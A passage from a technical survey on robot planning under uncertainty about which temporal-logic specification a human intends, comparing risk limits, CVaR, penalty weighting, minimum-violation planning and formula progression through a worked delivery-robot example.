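| 0.20 | 1 and 2 | Long route | Long route | 0.32 |
| 0.50 | 1 | Short route | Short route | 0.45 |

When δ is 0, the agent keeps every candidate, and the published criterion is the same as expected satisfaction. A robot with no tolerance for risk would therefore skip the scan. The highest success probability among the three plans is 0.68, so for any δ below 0.32, every plan's risk of failure exceeds the limit. A planner that enforced such a limit would have to report that no plan qualifies.

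The agent can also exceed the risk limit when its actions have certain outcomes. In Shah and colleagues' case 4, an agent with δ = 0.1 keeps the candidates with probabilities 0.80 and 0.15, but no run can satisfy both. The weighted sum gives more weight to the first, so the agent satisfies that one and fails with probability 0.20, twice the limit.

The criterion does respect its limit when some policy is certain to satisfy all the kept candidates, because that policy also has the highest weighted sum. This happened in case 3, where the agent could visit both places it kept. Shah and colleagues recommend the criterion, like the most-likely criterion, for saving computation. It can do that without a guarantee, but its name suggests one.

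### Which candidates to keep

Even a planner that insists on satisfying the whole kept set can fail because it has kept the wrong candidates. Suppose a robot has this belief:

- "Visit the office and never the lab" has probability 0.40.
- "Visit the lab" has probability 0.35.
- "Visit the kitchen and never the lab" has probability 0.25.

With δ = 0.4, the kept set needs a combined probability of at least 0.60. The two most probable candidates have a combined probability of 0.75, but the robot cannot satisfy both. If it visits just the office, it fails with probability 0.60. The office and kitchen candidates together have 0.65, and the robot can satisfy both by visiting the two rooms and staying out of the lab. Its risk of failure is then 0.35, which is within the limit. A planner that drops the least probable candidate before checking which ones can be satisfied together cannot select this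 pair.

A better rule would allow any set of candidates with enough combined probability and choose the set that the agent can satisfy best. For a finite list of candidates, this is the percentile criterion, also known as value at risk. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes Delage and Mannor's version, which looks for the policy that maximizes the performance level reached with probability at least 1 − δ under the belief. For formulas, performance is the satisfaction probability. In the three-room example, visiting the office and the kitchen is certain to satisfy candidates with a combined probability of 0.65. This exceeds the required 0.6 at δ = 0.4, so the value is 1.

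The number of possible sets of candidates doubles with each candidate, so 25 candidates give more than 33 million sets. According to the survey, optimizing the percentile criterion is NP-hard in general, even when only the rewards are uncertain. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019) approximates it by planning for the worst case over a chosen set of models. At a confidence level of 1, the agent can't drop any possibility, so the criterion is equivalent to planning for the worst case over all of them, as *Risk Aversion to Parameter Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2019) points out.

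*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that is uncertain about how the world works. The agent keeps the most probable world models until they cover more than a chosen share β of its belief, then follows the policy whose lowest expected reward across those models is highest. Applied to the delivery robot with β = 0.8, this rule keeps candidates 1 and 2 and selects the long route. With β = 0.9, it keeps all three and selects the route with a scan. Because the rule scores a plan by its minimum across the kept candidates instead of a weighted sum, a plan can't make up for never satisfying one of them by satisfying the others.

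Cohen and Hutter prove that, under an assumption about the class of models, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with high probability, never cause an event that has not happened before. A mentor who sometimes acts on the agent's behalf may still cause such an event. The designer doesn't need to know which events to worry about, but the true model must be in the agent's class of models, and the exact calculation is intractable.

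All these kept sets depend on the agent's belief, so the agent may drop the true formula if it gives that formula too little probability. Sundarsingh and colleagues avoid some of this dependence by calibrating their LTL translator. At each step, the translator keeps a set of possible answers large enough that, with probability at least 1 − α, every step's set contains the right answer, where α is a chosen error rate. This is true even if the language model's confidence scores rank the answers badly, although the sets may then become very large. The guarantee holds on average over instructions like those in the calibration examples. It covers only the translation, so a planner would still need to find a policy that satisfies the remaining formulas.

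### Completion against the risk of a violation

If any plan keeps the total probability of failure within δ, the plan with the highest expected satisfaction does too. A limit on total failure therefore affects which plan the agent chooses only if the agent also cares about something else, such as cost. The limit is more useful if it covers only prohibitions, because the agent can then maximize the probability of completing the task while staying within the limit.

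Each delivery plan's risk of breaking a true prohibition is the sum, over all candidates, of the belief in the candidate times the probability that a run breaks one of that candidate's prohibitions. The risk is 0.30 + 0.15 = 0.45 for the short route and 0.15 × 0.8 = 0.12 for the long route.

| Plan | Probability of delivering on time | Risk of breaking a true prohibition |
|---|---|---|
| Short route | 1.0 | 0.45 |
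| Long route | 0.8 | 0.12 |
| Long route with scan | 0.6 | 0 |

If the robot maximizes deliveries within the risk limit δ, it scans when δ is 0.05 or 0.10, takes the long route without scanning when δ is 0.20, and takes the short route when δ is 0.50. The choice changes at δ = 0.12 and δ = 0.45. Switching from the scan plan to the long route increases deliveries by 0.2 per run and risk by 0.12. Switching from the long route to the short route increases deliveries by another 0.2 per run and risk by another 0.33.

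A robot that can randomize would take all the risk that δ allows. At δ = 0.05, it could skip the scan in 42 percent of runs and raise its delivery rate from 0.60 to 0.68. At δ = 0.20, it could take the short route in 24 percent of runs and deliver 85 percent of parcels on time. A designer who thinks of δ as the most the robot should ever risk, not as an amount of risk to use up, may prefer to rule out randomizing.

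The limit must also specify how many deliveries it covers. On a single delivery, the long route has a risk of 0.12. If the robot makes ten deliveries without feedback, the probability of at least one violation is close to 0.15, because if candidate 3 is true, the robot will almost certainly deliver an unscanned parcel on time at least once. A limit of 0.13 would therefore allow the long route for one delivery but not for ten. Over many runs, the risk approaches the combined probability of the candidates that the plan can violate, which is the quantity that a kept set limits.

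The figure of 0.12 is also an average over possible human intentions. If candidate 3 is true, the robot breaks the scanning rule in 80 percent of its runs. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this problem with a committee whose members hold different theories, all equally compatible with the evidence. One member is right, but no one knows which. Averaging their predictions of harm can let the majority outvote the member who is right. Using the most alarming prediction would be safe, but it would give even the most implausible theory as much influence as any other.

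Bengio and colleagues look for the theory with the highest product of plausibility and predicted harm, and use that theory's prediction as the bound. For the long route, the only product above zero is 0.15 × 0.8, from candidate 3, so the bound is 0.8. For the short route, candidate 2 has the highest product and the bound is 1. A robot that rejected every plan with a bound above 0.2 would have to scan. Bengio and colleagues prove that, with enough independent observations, the bound is at least as high as the true probability of harm, if the true theory started with a nonzero probability.

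The proof assumes that different theories predict different observations, which may not hold for formulas. If people who don't require a scan always scan anyway, their demonstrations may never distinguish candidate 2 from candidate 3. An unlikely candidate can also determine the bound when the others predict no harm. If the list included "never hand over the parcel" at probability 0.001, the bound for the scan plan would be 0.6, because the robot delivers the parcel in 60 percent of runs and the plan violates no other candidate.

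### Averaging over the worst part of the belief

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, use worst-fraction averaging for agents that infer rewards from demonstrations. If f is the fraction of the belief to average over and p is a policy's satisfaction probability under a randomly drawn candidate, their definition becomes:

CVaR = the maximum over σ of σ − E[max(0, σ − p)] / f

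Here σ is a cut-off set by the calculation, and E is the average under the belief. The formula also works when the chosen fraction f includes only part of a candidate's probability. For the long route and f = 0.30, half of the worst part of the belief is candidate 3, which has probability 0.15 and which the route satisfies with probability 0. The other 0.15 comes from the remaining candidates, which the route satisfies with probability 0.8. The average satisfaction probability over this part is therefore 0.40. The formula gives the same result with σ = 0.8: 0.8 − (0.15 × 0.8) / 0.30 = 0.40.

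| Worst fraction of the belief | Short route | Long route | Long route with scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.30 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.60 |

For fractions f above 0.15, the long route's average is 0.8 × (f − 0.15) / f, which equals 0.6 when f is 0.6. The robot scans if f is below 0.6 and takes the long route without scanning if f is above 0.6. When f is 1, the rule maximizes expected satisfaction, and when f is very small, it maximizes the lowest entry in the satisfaction vector. The robot never takes the short route under this rule. Mixing plans doesn't help, because the candidates are nested and every policy does worst under candidate 3, then candidate 2, then candidate 1. If the candidates aren't nested, a mix can have a higher worst-fraction average than any single plan in it.

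Value at risk and CVaR can select different plans at the same level. With δ = 0.2, the long route has a value at risk of 0.8, because it satisfies candidates 1 and 2 with that probability and the remaining 0.15 of the belief doesn't count. Its CVaR, the average over the worst 20 percent of the belief, is only 0.2, so CVaR selects the scan. Brown and colleagues prefer CVaR partly because value at risk ignores rare catastrophes, and partly because a linear program can optimize CVaR in polynomial time. Their program uses expected action counts, as the one for minimax regret does, so the method carries over to a finite list of formulas.

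Brown and colleagues also let the designer combine the two averages, with weight λ on the ordinary one and 1 − λ on the worst-fraction one. If the fraction is 0.30, the long route scores 0.68λ + 0.40(1 − λ) and the scan plan scores 0.60 for any λ, so the robot scans unless λ is above about 0.71. They tested this on the problem of when a factory should replace machine parts. Waiting is cheap on average but occasionally very expensive, especially with older machines. An agent that considered only average cost never replaced anything, while one that considered only the worst 1 percent of 2,000 sampled cost functions always replaced parts in the oldest machines and sometimes in younger ones. Intermediate weights greatly reduced the worst losses for a small increase in average cost.

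The result depends on the quantity that the agent averages. In another test, a demonstration left it unclear how bad it was to cross red squares on a grid. An agent that averaged its own performance over the worst cases took a shortcut through one red square, because the white squares might also be bad. An agent that measured its performance against the demonstrator's avoided red squares. The delivery robot switches from the scan plan to the long route at a worst-case fraction of 0.6 if it averages satisfaction, but at 0.3 if it averages regret.

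*Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the approach to continuous states and actions. Neither version enforces a limit on violations, and Brown and colleagues say that their method does not guarantee safety.

### Two experiments with a quadrotor

Chou, Ozay and Berenson used a simulated four-rotor drone to test planning with a belief over geometric constraints. They assume that each demonstration is close to the optimal path that avoids the obstacles, so a detour is evidence of an obstacle. Their program finds all the constraints that would explain the demonstrations and, in these experiments, treats them as equally likely. The basic planning problem is to find the optimal path subject to a true chance constraint, which requires the path's probability of being safe to be at least 1 − ε, where ε plays the role of δ.

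In the first experiment, the quadrotor carried a load of unknown weight past an obstacle of uncertain size. The weight limited how hard the rotors could safely work. The quadrotor could not satisfy every possible constraint and still reach its goal within 30 time steps, so the planner looked for the path with the smallest risk. The quadrotor flew high enough to clear the obstacle at any of its possible sizes, at the risk that the climb would demand too much of the rotors. Whenever sensors reported a violation, it switched to a new plan.

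Chou and colleagues compared this belief-based planner with two others. The sampling planner drew possible constraints from the belief, one after another, until no path could satisfy them all, then used the last path it had found. The optimistic planner avoided only places that were certain to be unsafe. The belief-based planner averaged 0.54 violations before reaching the goal, compared with 1.30 for the sampling planner and 9.10 for the optimistic one.

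The predicted risks were accurate. The first path satisfied 69.1 percent of the possible constraints, and the four back-up plans satisfied between 55 and 98 percent of those that remained possible when the quadrotor needed them. These percentages imply an average of about 0.53 violations, very close to the observed average. However, the test constraints came from the same belief that the planner used, so the experiment shows that the planner used its belief well but doesn't test whether the belief was right.

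The second experiment used a maze with five obstacles of uncertain size, which the quadrotor could measure from two metres away. A belief-based planner balanced total control effort against the probability that a path was clear, and extra constraints ensured that the quadrotor could always brake before a collision. Its average control effort was 1.28. A planner that used only paths guaranteed to be safe required 6.29, nearly five times as much, because it went around every possible obstacle. An optimistic planner averaged 5.51 because it often explored a probable dead end and had to turn back.

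Neither experiment fixed a risk level in advance. The planner minimized the risk in the first and the ratio of cost to the probability of safety in the second. The results support using a belief instead of ignoring it or guarding against everything, but they don't show how well a limit such as δ = 0.1 works.

### From obstacles to temporal formulas

An obstacle is a simple prohibition, written G ¬u, where u means "the quadrotor is in the obstacle". A list of possible obstacles is then a list of candidate formulas of this form, so the comparison between the planners should also apply to prohibitions such as "never enter corridor c". An agent will take long detours if it obeys every possible prohibition, and it will break some prohibitions if it obeys only the certain ones.

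Other features of the experiments don't carry over so easily. The planner treated the quadrotor's movements as predictable, so each path either satisfied a given constraint or violated it. The risk was then the total probability the planner assigned to the constraints that the path violated. When delays are random, the planner must also weight each candidate's probability by the chance that the path violates it. Ordering rules need a memory of earlier events, which a map of obstacles doesn't provide. The quadrotor could also replan because its sensors detected violations, but a robot that enters a forbidden corridor has no collision to detect.

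In a third test by Chou and colleagues, with a robot arm reaching around a shelf, the true constraint wasn't among the candidates. The program assumed that a single box-shaped obstacle explained the demonstrations, and the arm hit a second box that wasn't in its model. No single box could explain both the demonstrations and the collision, so the program added another box and planned again. An agent with a set of candidate formulas could likewise detect that the true formula was missing if feedback ruled out every candidate. Without feedback, it would keep reporting a low risk. Chou and colleagues name planning with beliefs over temporal-logic formulas as future work.

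Planners that combine temporal logic with risk limits may bound a risk other than that of inferring the wrong formula. *Belief Space Planning for Risk Signal Temporal Logic via Mixed-Integer Convex Programming* includes risk measures in the propositions, so a condition on the robot's position becomes a condition on its estimate of that position. This limits the risk from poor measurements when the robot already knows the formula.

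### Later tests of a chosen risk level

Chou, Wang and Berenson (2021), in *Gaussian Process Constraint Learning for Scalable Chance-Constrained Motion Planning from Demonstrations*, set the risk limit in advance. Their program learns a smooth estimate of which places are unsafe, with a measure of uncertainty at each point, and accepts only paths that are safe with probability at least 0.9. It computes this probability for the whole path. If a path had 30 points that were each safe with probability 0.9, and the points were independent, the whole path would be safe only 4 percent of the time. Rules with "always" also apply to a whole run, so limiting the risk at each step would not be enough.

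Five planned paths for a simulated car and six for a quadrotor were all safe. This is encouraging but weak evidence about the risk limit, because eleven paths with independent risks of 10 percent would all be safe about 31 percent of the time. The tests also showed that caution led the program to reject many safe places. Using its best estimate for the car's terrain, the program wrongly marked 1.7 percent of places as safe and 0.4 percent as unsafe. With a large margin for uncertainty, it wrongly marked only 0.04 percent as safe but 66 percent as unsafe. Most of the places wrongly marked as unsafe were far from any demonstration.

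*Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for learning a constraint that should be at least as strict as the true one, at a confidence level the designer chooses. At a level of 70 percent, an agent that always obeys the learned constraint breaks the true one at most 30 percent of the time. In tests with five simulated robots, the violation rate fell below 30 percent for all but the pendulum, on which the competing methods did even worse.

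On a simulated walking robot, Subramanian and colleagues raised the confidence level from 30 to 90 percent in steps. Each increase reduced both violations and reward. More demonstrations eased this trade-off. With the confidence level fixed at 80 percent, the robot earned more reward after 200 demonstrations than after 100, and still more after 300, while its violation rate still fell below 20 percent. A designer who finds a policy too cautious at the chosen risk level can therefore collect more demonstrations before accepting more risk.

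## Weighing a rule's probability against the cost of breaking it

A belief gives the probability that each rule is real, but not how bad it would be to break it. Neither expected satisfaction nor a chance constraint distinguishes a minor violation from a dangerous one, so to account for harm, an agent also needs a measure of how bad breaking each rule would be.

### Separate prices for prohibitions and achievements

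The designer can split each candidate into its achievement and its prohibitions and give each part its own price. All three delivery candidates contain the same achievement, F d, so a missed delivery can serve as the unit of cost. The price of breaking a prohibition is then a multiple of that unit. A plan's expected cost is its probability of missing the delivery, plus the following product for each prohibition:

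(probability that the prohibition is real) × (its price) × (probability that a run breaks it)

The corridor rule is real with probability 0.45, the combined belief in candidates 2 and 3.

Setting the scan aside for now, let L be the loss from entering a forbidden corridor. The short route never misses a delivery but always enters the corridor, so its expected loss is 0.45L. The long route misses 20 percent of deliveries but never enters the corridor, so its expected loss is 0.2. The short route is better only if 0.45L is less than 0.2, so L must be below about 0.44, which makes a late parcel more than twice as bad as entering a forbidden corridor.

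If the corridor rule has probability q, the two routes have the same expected cost when q = 0.2 / L. The robot should therefore avoid the corridor if the rule's probability is above 20 percent when L = 1, or above 2 percent when L = 10. A robot using the most-likely criterion would drive through the corridor at either probability.

Handing over an unscanned parcel when the human required a scan can have its own penalty, S. The expected costs are then 0.45L + 0.15S for the short route, 0.2 + 0.12S for the long route and 0.4 for the long route with a scan.

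| Corridor price L | Scan price S | Short route | Long route | Long route with scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 1 | 4.65 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 10 | 1.95 | 1.40 | 0.40 |

When both penalties are 1, the short route has an expected penalty of 0.60, although it fails the true formula with a probability of only 0.45. The expected penalty is higher because the robot breaks two rules if candidate 3 is true, which counts as only one failure in the satisfaction probability. A planner that maximizes this probability therefore gains nothing by following a candidate's other rules after the first violation. Once the robot has entered the corridor, scanning the parcel can no longer satisfy candidate 3, so the planner has no reason to scan. With separate penalties, scanning still reduces the expected penalty because it avoids the second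 violation if candidate 3 is true.

### Finding the prices

Demonstrations give little information about how bad it is to break a rule. Suppose a demonstrator knows that the corridor is off limits, faces the same delays as the robot and takes the long route. This shows that the demonstrator would accept a 0.2 chance of a late delivery rather than definitely break the rule, so L is at least 0.2. The robot is less sure of the rule and needs to know whether L is above 0.44, which the demonstration doesn't reveal.

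A person could answer that question directly by saying whether a late parcel is more than twice as bad as a trip through a forbidden corridor. The exact ratio doesn't matter as long as it is clearly above or below two.

If the penalty S for breaking a rule is itself uncertain, the robot can use its average. Suppose that a required scan has a 90 percent chance of being a formality, with a penalty of 0.5 for skipping it, and a 10 percent chance of being a safety check, with a penalty of 50. The average penalty is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 50 = 5.45. This is above the threshold of about 1.67, so the robot should scan, even though the scan is probably not required and would probably be a formality if it were.

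### Planning with rules that are all in force

Much of the research on weighted and ranked rules concerns agents that know the rules but can't obey them all. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* gives an example from Singapore's driving handbooks, which suggest leaving a one-metre gap when passing a parked vehicle and prohibit crossing a solid double white line. If someone has parked badly beside such a line, a car may be unable to pass without breaking one of these rules.

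In these situations, every policy has zero probability of satisfying all the rules, so maximizing that probability doesn't help the agent choose between policies. *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2018) addresses this by letting the agent suspend rules temporarily. Each rule is an LTL formula with a weight and an automaton that tracks what remains to be satisfied. At each step, the agent chooses an action and which rules, if any, to suspend. Suspending a rule leaves its automaton in its current state, as if the step had not happened, and adds a penalty equal to the rule's weight. The planner looks for the policy with the lowest expected total penalty, discounted by 1 percent per step.

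Their simulated vacuum robot has four rules:

- Keep all rooms clean (weight 1).
- Don't talk to people while they are speaking (weight 5).
- Don't get damaged (weight 200).
- Don't injure people or allow them to be injured (weight 40,000).

With only the cleaning rule, the robot sometimes suspends it to recharge, because a flat battery would stop it from cleaning ever again. The other three situations involve conflicts between rules:

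| Situation | What the robot does | Cost | Alternative | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A puddle that would damage the robot dries up in three steps | Waits | 2.97 | Vacuums the puddle | 200 |
| Broken glass would injure a person who may walk in, and the robot can't warn them | Vacuums the glass and gets damaged | 200 | Leaves the glass for one step | At least 5,001 |
| The same glass, but the robot can warn the person, who is on the phone | Interrupts the call and leaves the glass | 103.96 | Vacuums the glass | 200 |

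The figure of 5,001 is the expected cost of an injury plus 1 for the dirty floor. The person has a 0.125 chance of walking into the room at each step, so the expected cost of an injury is 0.125 × 40,000 = 5,000. This probability describes what the person will do, since the robot is certain that it must prevent injuries.

The last decision depends heavily on the discount. Leaving the glass forever costs 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² and so on, which adds up to 100. If each step's costs counted 0.1 percent less than the previous step's, the total would be 1,000, and vacuuming the glass, which costs 200, would be the better choice. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that it is debatable whether future violations should count for less.

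### Minimum-violation planning

*Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications* gives the robot a reward for each formula it satisfies and looks for the path with the highest total. The paper combines the formulas in one automaton, attaches the rewards to its transitions and searches once. The obvious alternative, checking whether a path can satisfy each subset of the n formulas, could require 2ⁿ searches.

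This version treats a brief violation the same as a long one. Others measure the size of each violation, which *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* calls the level of unsafety. One definition adds the time the car spends in unsafe states to the number of unsafe moves it makes. The rules form a hierarchy. In one example, avoiding collisions is at the top, staying on the road comes next, and keeping clear of other vehicles shares the lowest level with staying in the correct lane. Weights compare only rules on the same level. Each path has a list of unsafety totals, one per level, followed by its travel time. The planner compares two paths' lists from the top level down and chooses the path with the lower value at the first difference. This is called lexicographic order, like the order of words in a dictionary.

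The measure of violation should not reward the car for obeying a rule by a wide margin. Otherwise, the car could leave the road to get farther from vehicles it was already in no danger of hitting.

These planners may also rank the goal above every prohibition. *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning* (2013) considers only trajectories that reach the goal and chooses the least unsafe, breaking ties by cost. A delivery robot that worked this way would break any rule if that were the only way to deliver a parcel.

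### A lexicographic planner from 2026

Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, rank all the rules from most to least important, with no ties. They argue that hand-picked weights are easy to misinterpret and often need changing from one scenario to the next. However, a strict ranking can let a negligible difference under the top rule outweigh a large difference under the next. For example, a trajectory with costs of 3.005 under the top rule and 100 under the next beats one with costs of 3.006 and 2.

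Their program therefore sorts the violations of each rule into a limited number of grades and combines the grades into one number. In their example, a car comes up behind a broken-down vehicle. Collisions have grades 0 and 1, lack of progress has grades 0 to 6, and leaving the lane has grades 0 to 3. The program gives each rule enough binary digits for its grades, with the most important rule first. This is equivalent to weighting collisions by 32, lack of progress by 4 and leaving the lane by 1. The worst grades for progress and lane-keeping add up to 6 × 4 + 3 = 27, so they cannot outweigh a collision.

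A trajectory that passes the vehicle and returns to the lane scores 5. One that stays in the lane but makes little progress scores 20, and one that makes some progress but ends in a collision scores 48. Passing has the lowest score, so the car should pass. Halder and colleagues add that a safety operator or an automated check should approve deliberate rule violations like this one before the car carries them out.

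Because each trajectory has a single score, the program needs to optimize only once. The usual alternative optimizes one rule at a time and doesn't allow later steps to worsen earlier results. In 1,750 simulated traffic scenarios with 12 rules, that method found no solution in 51.3 percent of cases. In the others, it took 4.9 seconds on average, compared with 0.38 seconds for the new method, and the solutions were almost equally good. A drawback of the grades is that a less important rule can decide between two trajectories when their violations of a more important rule fall into the same grade.

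### Conflicting rules and rival hypotheses

A car that crosses the double white line in Singapore has definitely broken a rule, and the planner has to make sure it was the less important one. But a delivery robot that drives through corridor c may not have broken any rule, because if candidate 1 is true, using the corridor does no harm that needs to be weighed against the faster delivery.

A rule's probability is easy to confuse with its importance. *Notions of Safety with Uncertainty in Specifications*, an abstract about the four criteria of Shah and colleagues, describes a driver who crosses a solid centerline to pass a stopped vehicle or a cyclist. It treats this as a case of a probability distribution over formulas. But the driver knows that the centerline rule exists. If the rule has a "probability" of 0.3 in such a distribution, that number has to represent the rule's importance, or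 perhaps how often good drivers obey it. It would then be misleading to read expected satisfaction as the probability of doing what the human wants.

Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, draw a similar distinction between their problem and planning with several objectives. They study agents that are unsure which ethical theory to follow, so only one of the reward functions may be the true one.

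The difference also affects what the robot should do with new information. Evidence about what the human wants can rule out a candidate, which the robot can then ignore, but learning more about two conflicting traffic rules that both apply doesn't remove the conflict. A robot given opposite orders by two managers will also disobey one of them on every run. If the two orders are instead guesses about what one manager wants, a run can be completely right.

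A minimum-violation planner, built for conflicting rules, can also handle rival hypotheses if its rewards are the candidates' probabilities. In a predictable environment, the plan with the highest total reward then has the highest expected satisfaction. Ranking the candidates by probability can give a different result, because it amounts to the most-likely criterion with a rule for breaking ties. *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications* notes that rewards of 2ⁿ⁻¹, 2ⁿ⁻² and so on down to 1 produce a lexicographic order. For three candidates with probabilities 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, these rewards are 4, 2 and 1. If the robot can satisfy either the first candidate or the other two together, it chooses the first, because 4 is more than 3. It then succeeds with probability 0.40 when it could have succeeded with probability 0.60.

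The designer can multiply the penalty for breaking each prohibition by the probability that the prohibition is real, and give the planner the result as a weight. With a penalty of L = 10 and a probability of 0.45, entering corridor c would have a weight of 4.5. In norm suspension, the robot would incur this weight at every step it spent in the corridor, so the designer would also have to decide whether L is the penalty for one visit or for one step.

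### Comparing satisfaction across formulas

These penalties rely on a missed delivery being equally bad whichever candidate is true. That is plausible for the delivery robot, because all its candidates include the same delivery for the same person. It is less obvious when the candidates have nothing in common, such as "visit the lab" and "water the plants". There is then no shared task to use as a unit for the penalties, and satisfying one candidate might matter far more than satisfying the other.

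Philosophers face a harder version of this problem when they ask how to act without knowing which moral theory is true. One proposal, called My Favourite Theory, resembles the most-likely criterion: follow the theory with the highest probability. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) prefer to maximize expected choiceworthiness, which is the average of how good an option is according to each theory, weighted by the theories' probabilities. This is only their default, because it requires the theories to share a common scale. In an example from Ecoffet and Lehman, a theory measured in "micro-utils" would dominate one measured in "utils" just because of its units.

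Satisfaction probabilities avoid this difference in units because they all run from 0 to 1, but satisfying one formula with certainty may still be worth more than satisfying another.

When there is no natural scale, one remedy is to rescale each theory's values according to how they vary across the options. The Alignment Forum post *intertheoretic utility comparison examples* describes two ways to do this. One sets each theory's worst option to 0 and its best to 1, while the other sets the average option to 0 and the best to 1. Ecoffet and Lehman use variance normalization, which subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the values are. Applied to the satisfaction vectors of the three delivery plans and weighted by the robot's belief, these methods give the following scores:

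| Scaling | Short route | Long route | Long route with scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (expected satisfaction) | 0.550 | 0.680 | 0.600 |
| Worst 0, best 1 | 0.550 | 0.575 | 0.375 |
| Average 0, best 1 | 0.055 | 0.225 | −0.280 |
| Variance normalization | 0.156 | 0.188 | −0.344 |

The long route ranks first every time, but scanning falls from second place to last. The three plans differ by at most 0.4 under candidate 1 and by at most 0.8 under candidate 2. Rescaling enlarges the smaller differences and so gives candidate 1 more influence, even though the robot's choice of route matters less if candidate 1 is true.

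As with minimax regret, the results also depend on options the robot would never choose. If it could leave the parcel at the depot, which satisfies none of the candidates, the scores on the worst-to-best scale would become 0.550 for the short route, 0.740 for the long route and 0.705 for the long route with scan. Scanning would then move back into second place. If the belief were 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15, adding the depot option would change the winner from the short route to the long one.

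Ecoffet and Lehman found the same effect in a simulated trolley problem, where an agent could let a trolley hit several people or divert it so that it hit one. The agent became less likely to divert the trolley when they added a "doomsday" action, which harmed a great many people and was bad under both of the agent's theories. The utilitarian theory favoured diverting the trolley, but it also gave doomsday by far the lowest value. That low value increased the variance of the theory's values and so reduced the theory's influence on the choice between the other two actions.

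Rescaling therefore seems a poor substitute for penalties for violations when the candidate specifications describe what one person wants. Two moral theories may have no common scale, but a person can usually say whether a late parcel is worse than an unscanned one. Ecoffet and Lehman themselves suggest that researchers could try to derive a common scale from human judgements. If there is nobody to ask, expected satisfaction remains the simpler default.

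### When large weights block all action

If an agent multiplies each rule's penalty by the rule's probability, a very unlikely rule can determine what the agent does when its penalty is high enough. Suppose the learner gives a probability of 0.001 to "never hand over the parcel", and the penalty for breaking this rule is K times the penalty for a missed delivery. Each delivery then adds an expected penalty of 0.001K, from the case where the rule is real, and avoids an expected penalty of 0.999, from the case where it isn't. Once K is above 999, the agent should never deliver anything. MacAskill and colleagues discuss this kind of problem under the name "fanaticism".

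Kasenberg and Scheutz's example uses weights this large, giving the rule against injuries 40,000 times the weight of the cleaning rule. A robot unsure which rules were real would leave a room dirty for a step to avoid a chance of just over 1 in 40,000 of breaking a rule that important. A strict ranking is more extreme, because if every prohibition ranks above delivery, any chance of breaking one is enough to stop the robot.

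One response is to accept the result. A 1 in 1,000 chance that the parcel contains something that would kill the recipient is a good reason not to hand it over. But a learner rarely has evidence for such a precise probability. The demonstrations may be equally consistent with 0.001 and 0.00001, yet with K = 10,000, the robot should refuse to deliver in the first case and deliver in the second. An equally unlikely candidate may also favor delivery, such as "deliver at once, because the parcel contains urgent medicine". If the learner lists only one of the two, the robot's behavior depends on which one it happened to list.

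The designer could instead cap the penalties. If no violation carries a penalty greater than that for 100 missed deliveries, a prohibition with a probability below about 1 percent can't stop deliveries by itself. Another option is to ignore prohibitions below some probability, much as Halder and colleagues ignore small differences in the size of a violation. But small risks add up. If the belief contains 20 candidates with a probability of 0.4 percent each, and each prohibits the delivery for a different reason, the chance that one of them is true is 8 percent. A cutoff of 1 percent should therefore apply to the total probability that the delivery is prohibited, not to each candidate separately.

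Both remedies also weaken the robot's protection against real but unlikely dangers. They are easier to justify when the low probability comes from a learner that assigns some probability to every formula it can represent than when it comes from accident records.

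## Computing a policy for a belief over formulas

To find a policy in a realistic environment, the planner must track what each candidate formula still requires. Shah and colleagues do this by compiling the candidates and their probabilities into an ordinary MDP with a reward.

### Formula progression

Compilation relies on formula progression, which updates a formula after each step. Given a formula and the propositions that are true now, progression returns the formula that must hold from the next step on for the original to hold from this one. The rules for the operators used here are:

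- F p becomes "true" if p is true now, and otherwise stays F p.
- G p becomes "false" if p is false now, and otherwise stays G p.
- p U q becomes "true" if q is true now, stays p U q if only p is true, and becomes "false" if neither is.

To progress several formulas joined with "and", the planner progresses each part and simplifies the result. In the delivery example, candidate 3 is F d ∧ G ¬c ∧ (¬d U s). Once the robot scans the parcel, the last part becomes "true" and F d ∧ G ¬c remains, which is candidate 2. If the robot hands over the parcel without scanning it first, the last part becomes "false", and so does the whole formula. The planner can discard the history, because the remaining formula contains everything about the past that still matters.

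### Building the joint automaton

Each candidate can progress to only a finite number of remaining formulas, which become the states of a small automaton. A state is terminal if its formula is "true", "false" or a prohibition with nothing left to achieve.

Shah and colleagues illustrate the next step with two candidate formulas. The first has probability 0.3 and requires the agent to avoid T0 and visit W1 and then W2. The second has probability 0.7 and requires the agent to avoid T0 and visit W2, whether or not it visits W1. The formulas' automata have four and three states respectively, so there are 12 possible pairs of states.

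Most of these pairs can never occur. To find the ones that can, the planner uses breadth-first search. It starts with the pair of original formulas, progresses both under every combination of truth values, and adds any new pairs to a list. It then does the same for each pair on the list until no new ones appear. Here it finds five:

| What the agent has done | First candidate still requires | Second candidate still requires | Reward |
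|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | Avoid T0, visit W1, then W2 | Avoid T0, visit W2 | 0 |
| Visited W1 | Avoid T0, visit W2 | Avoid T0, visit W2 | 0 |
| Visited W1, then W2 | Avoid T0 | Avoid T0 | 1.0 |
| Visited W2 without W1 | (violated) | Avoid T0 | 0.4 |
| Visited T0 before finishing | (violated) | (violated) | −1.0 |

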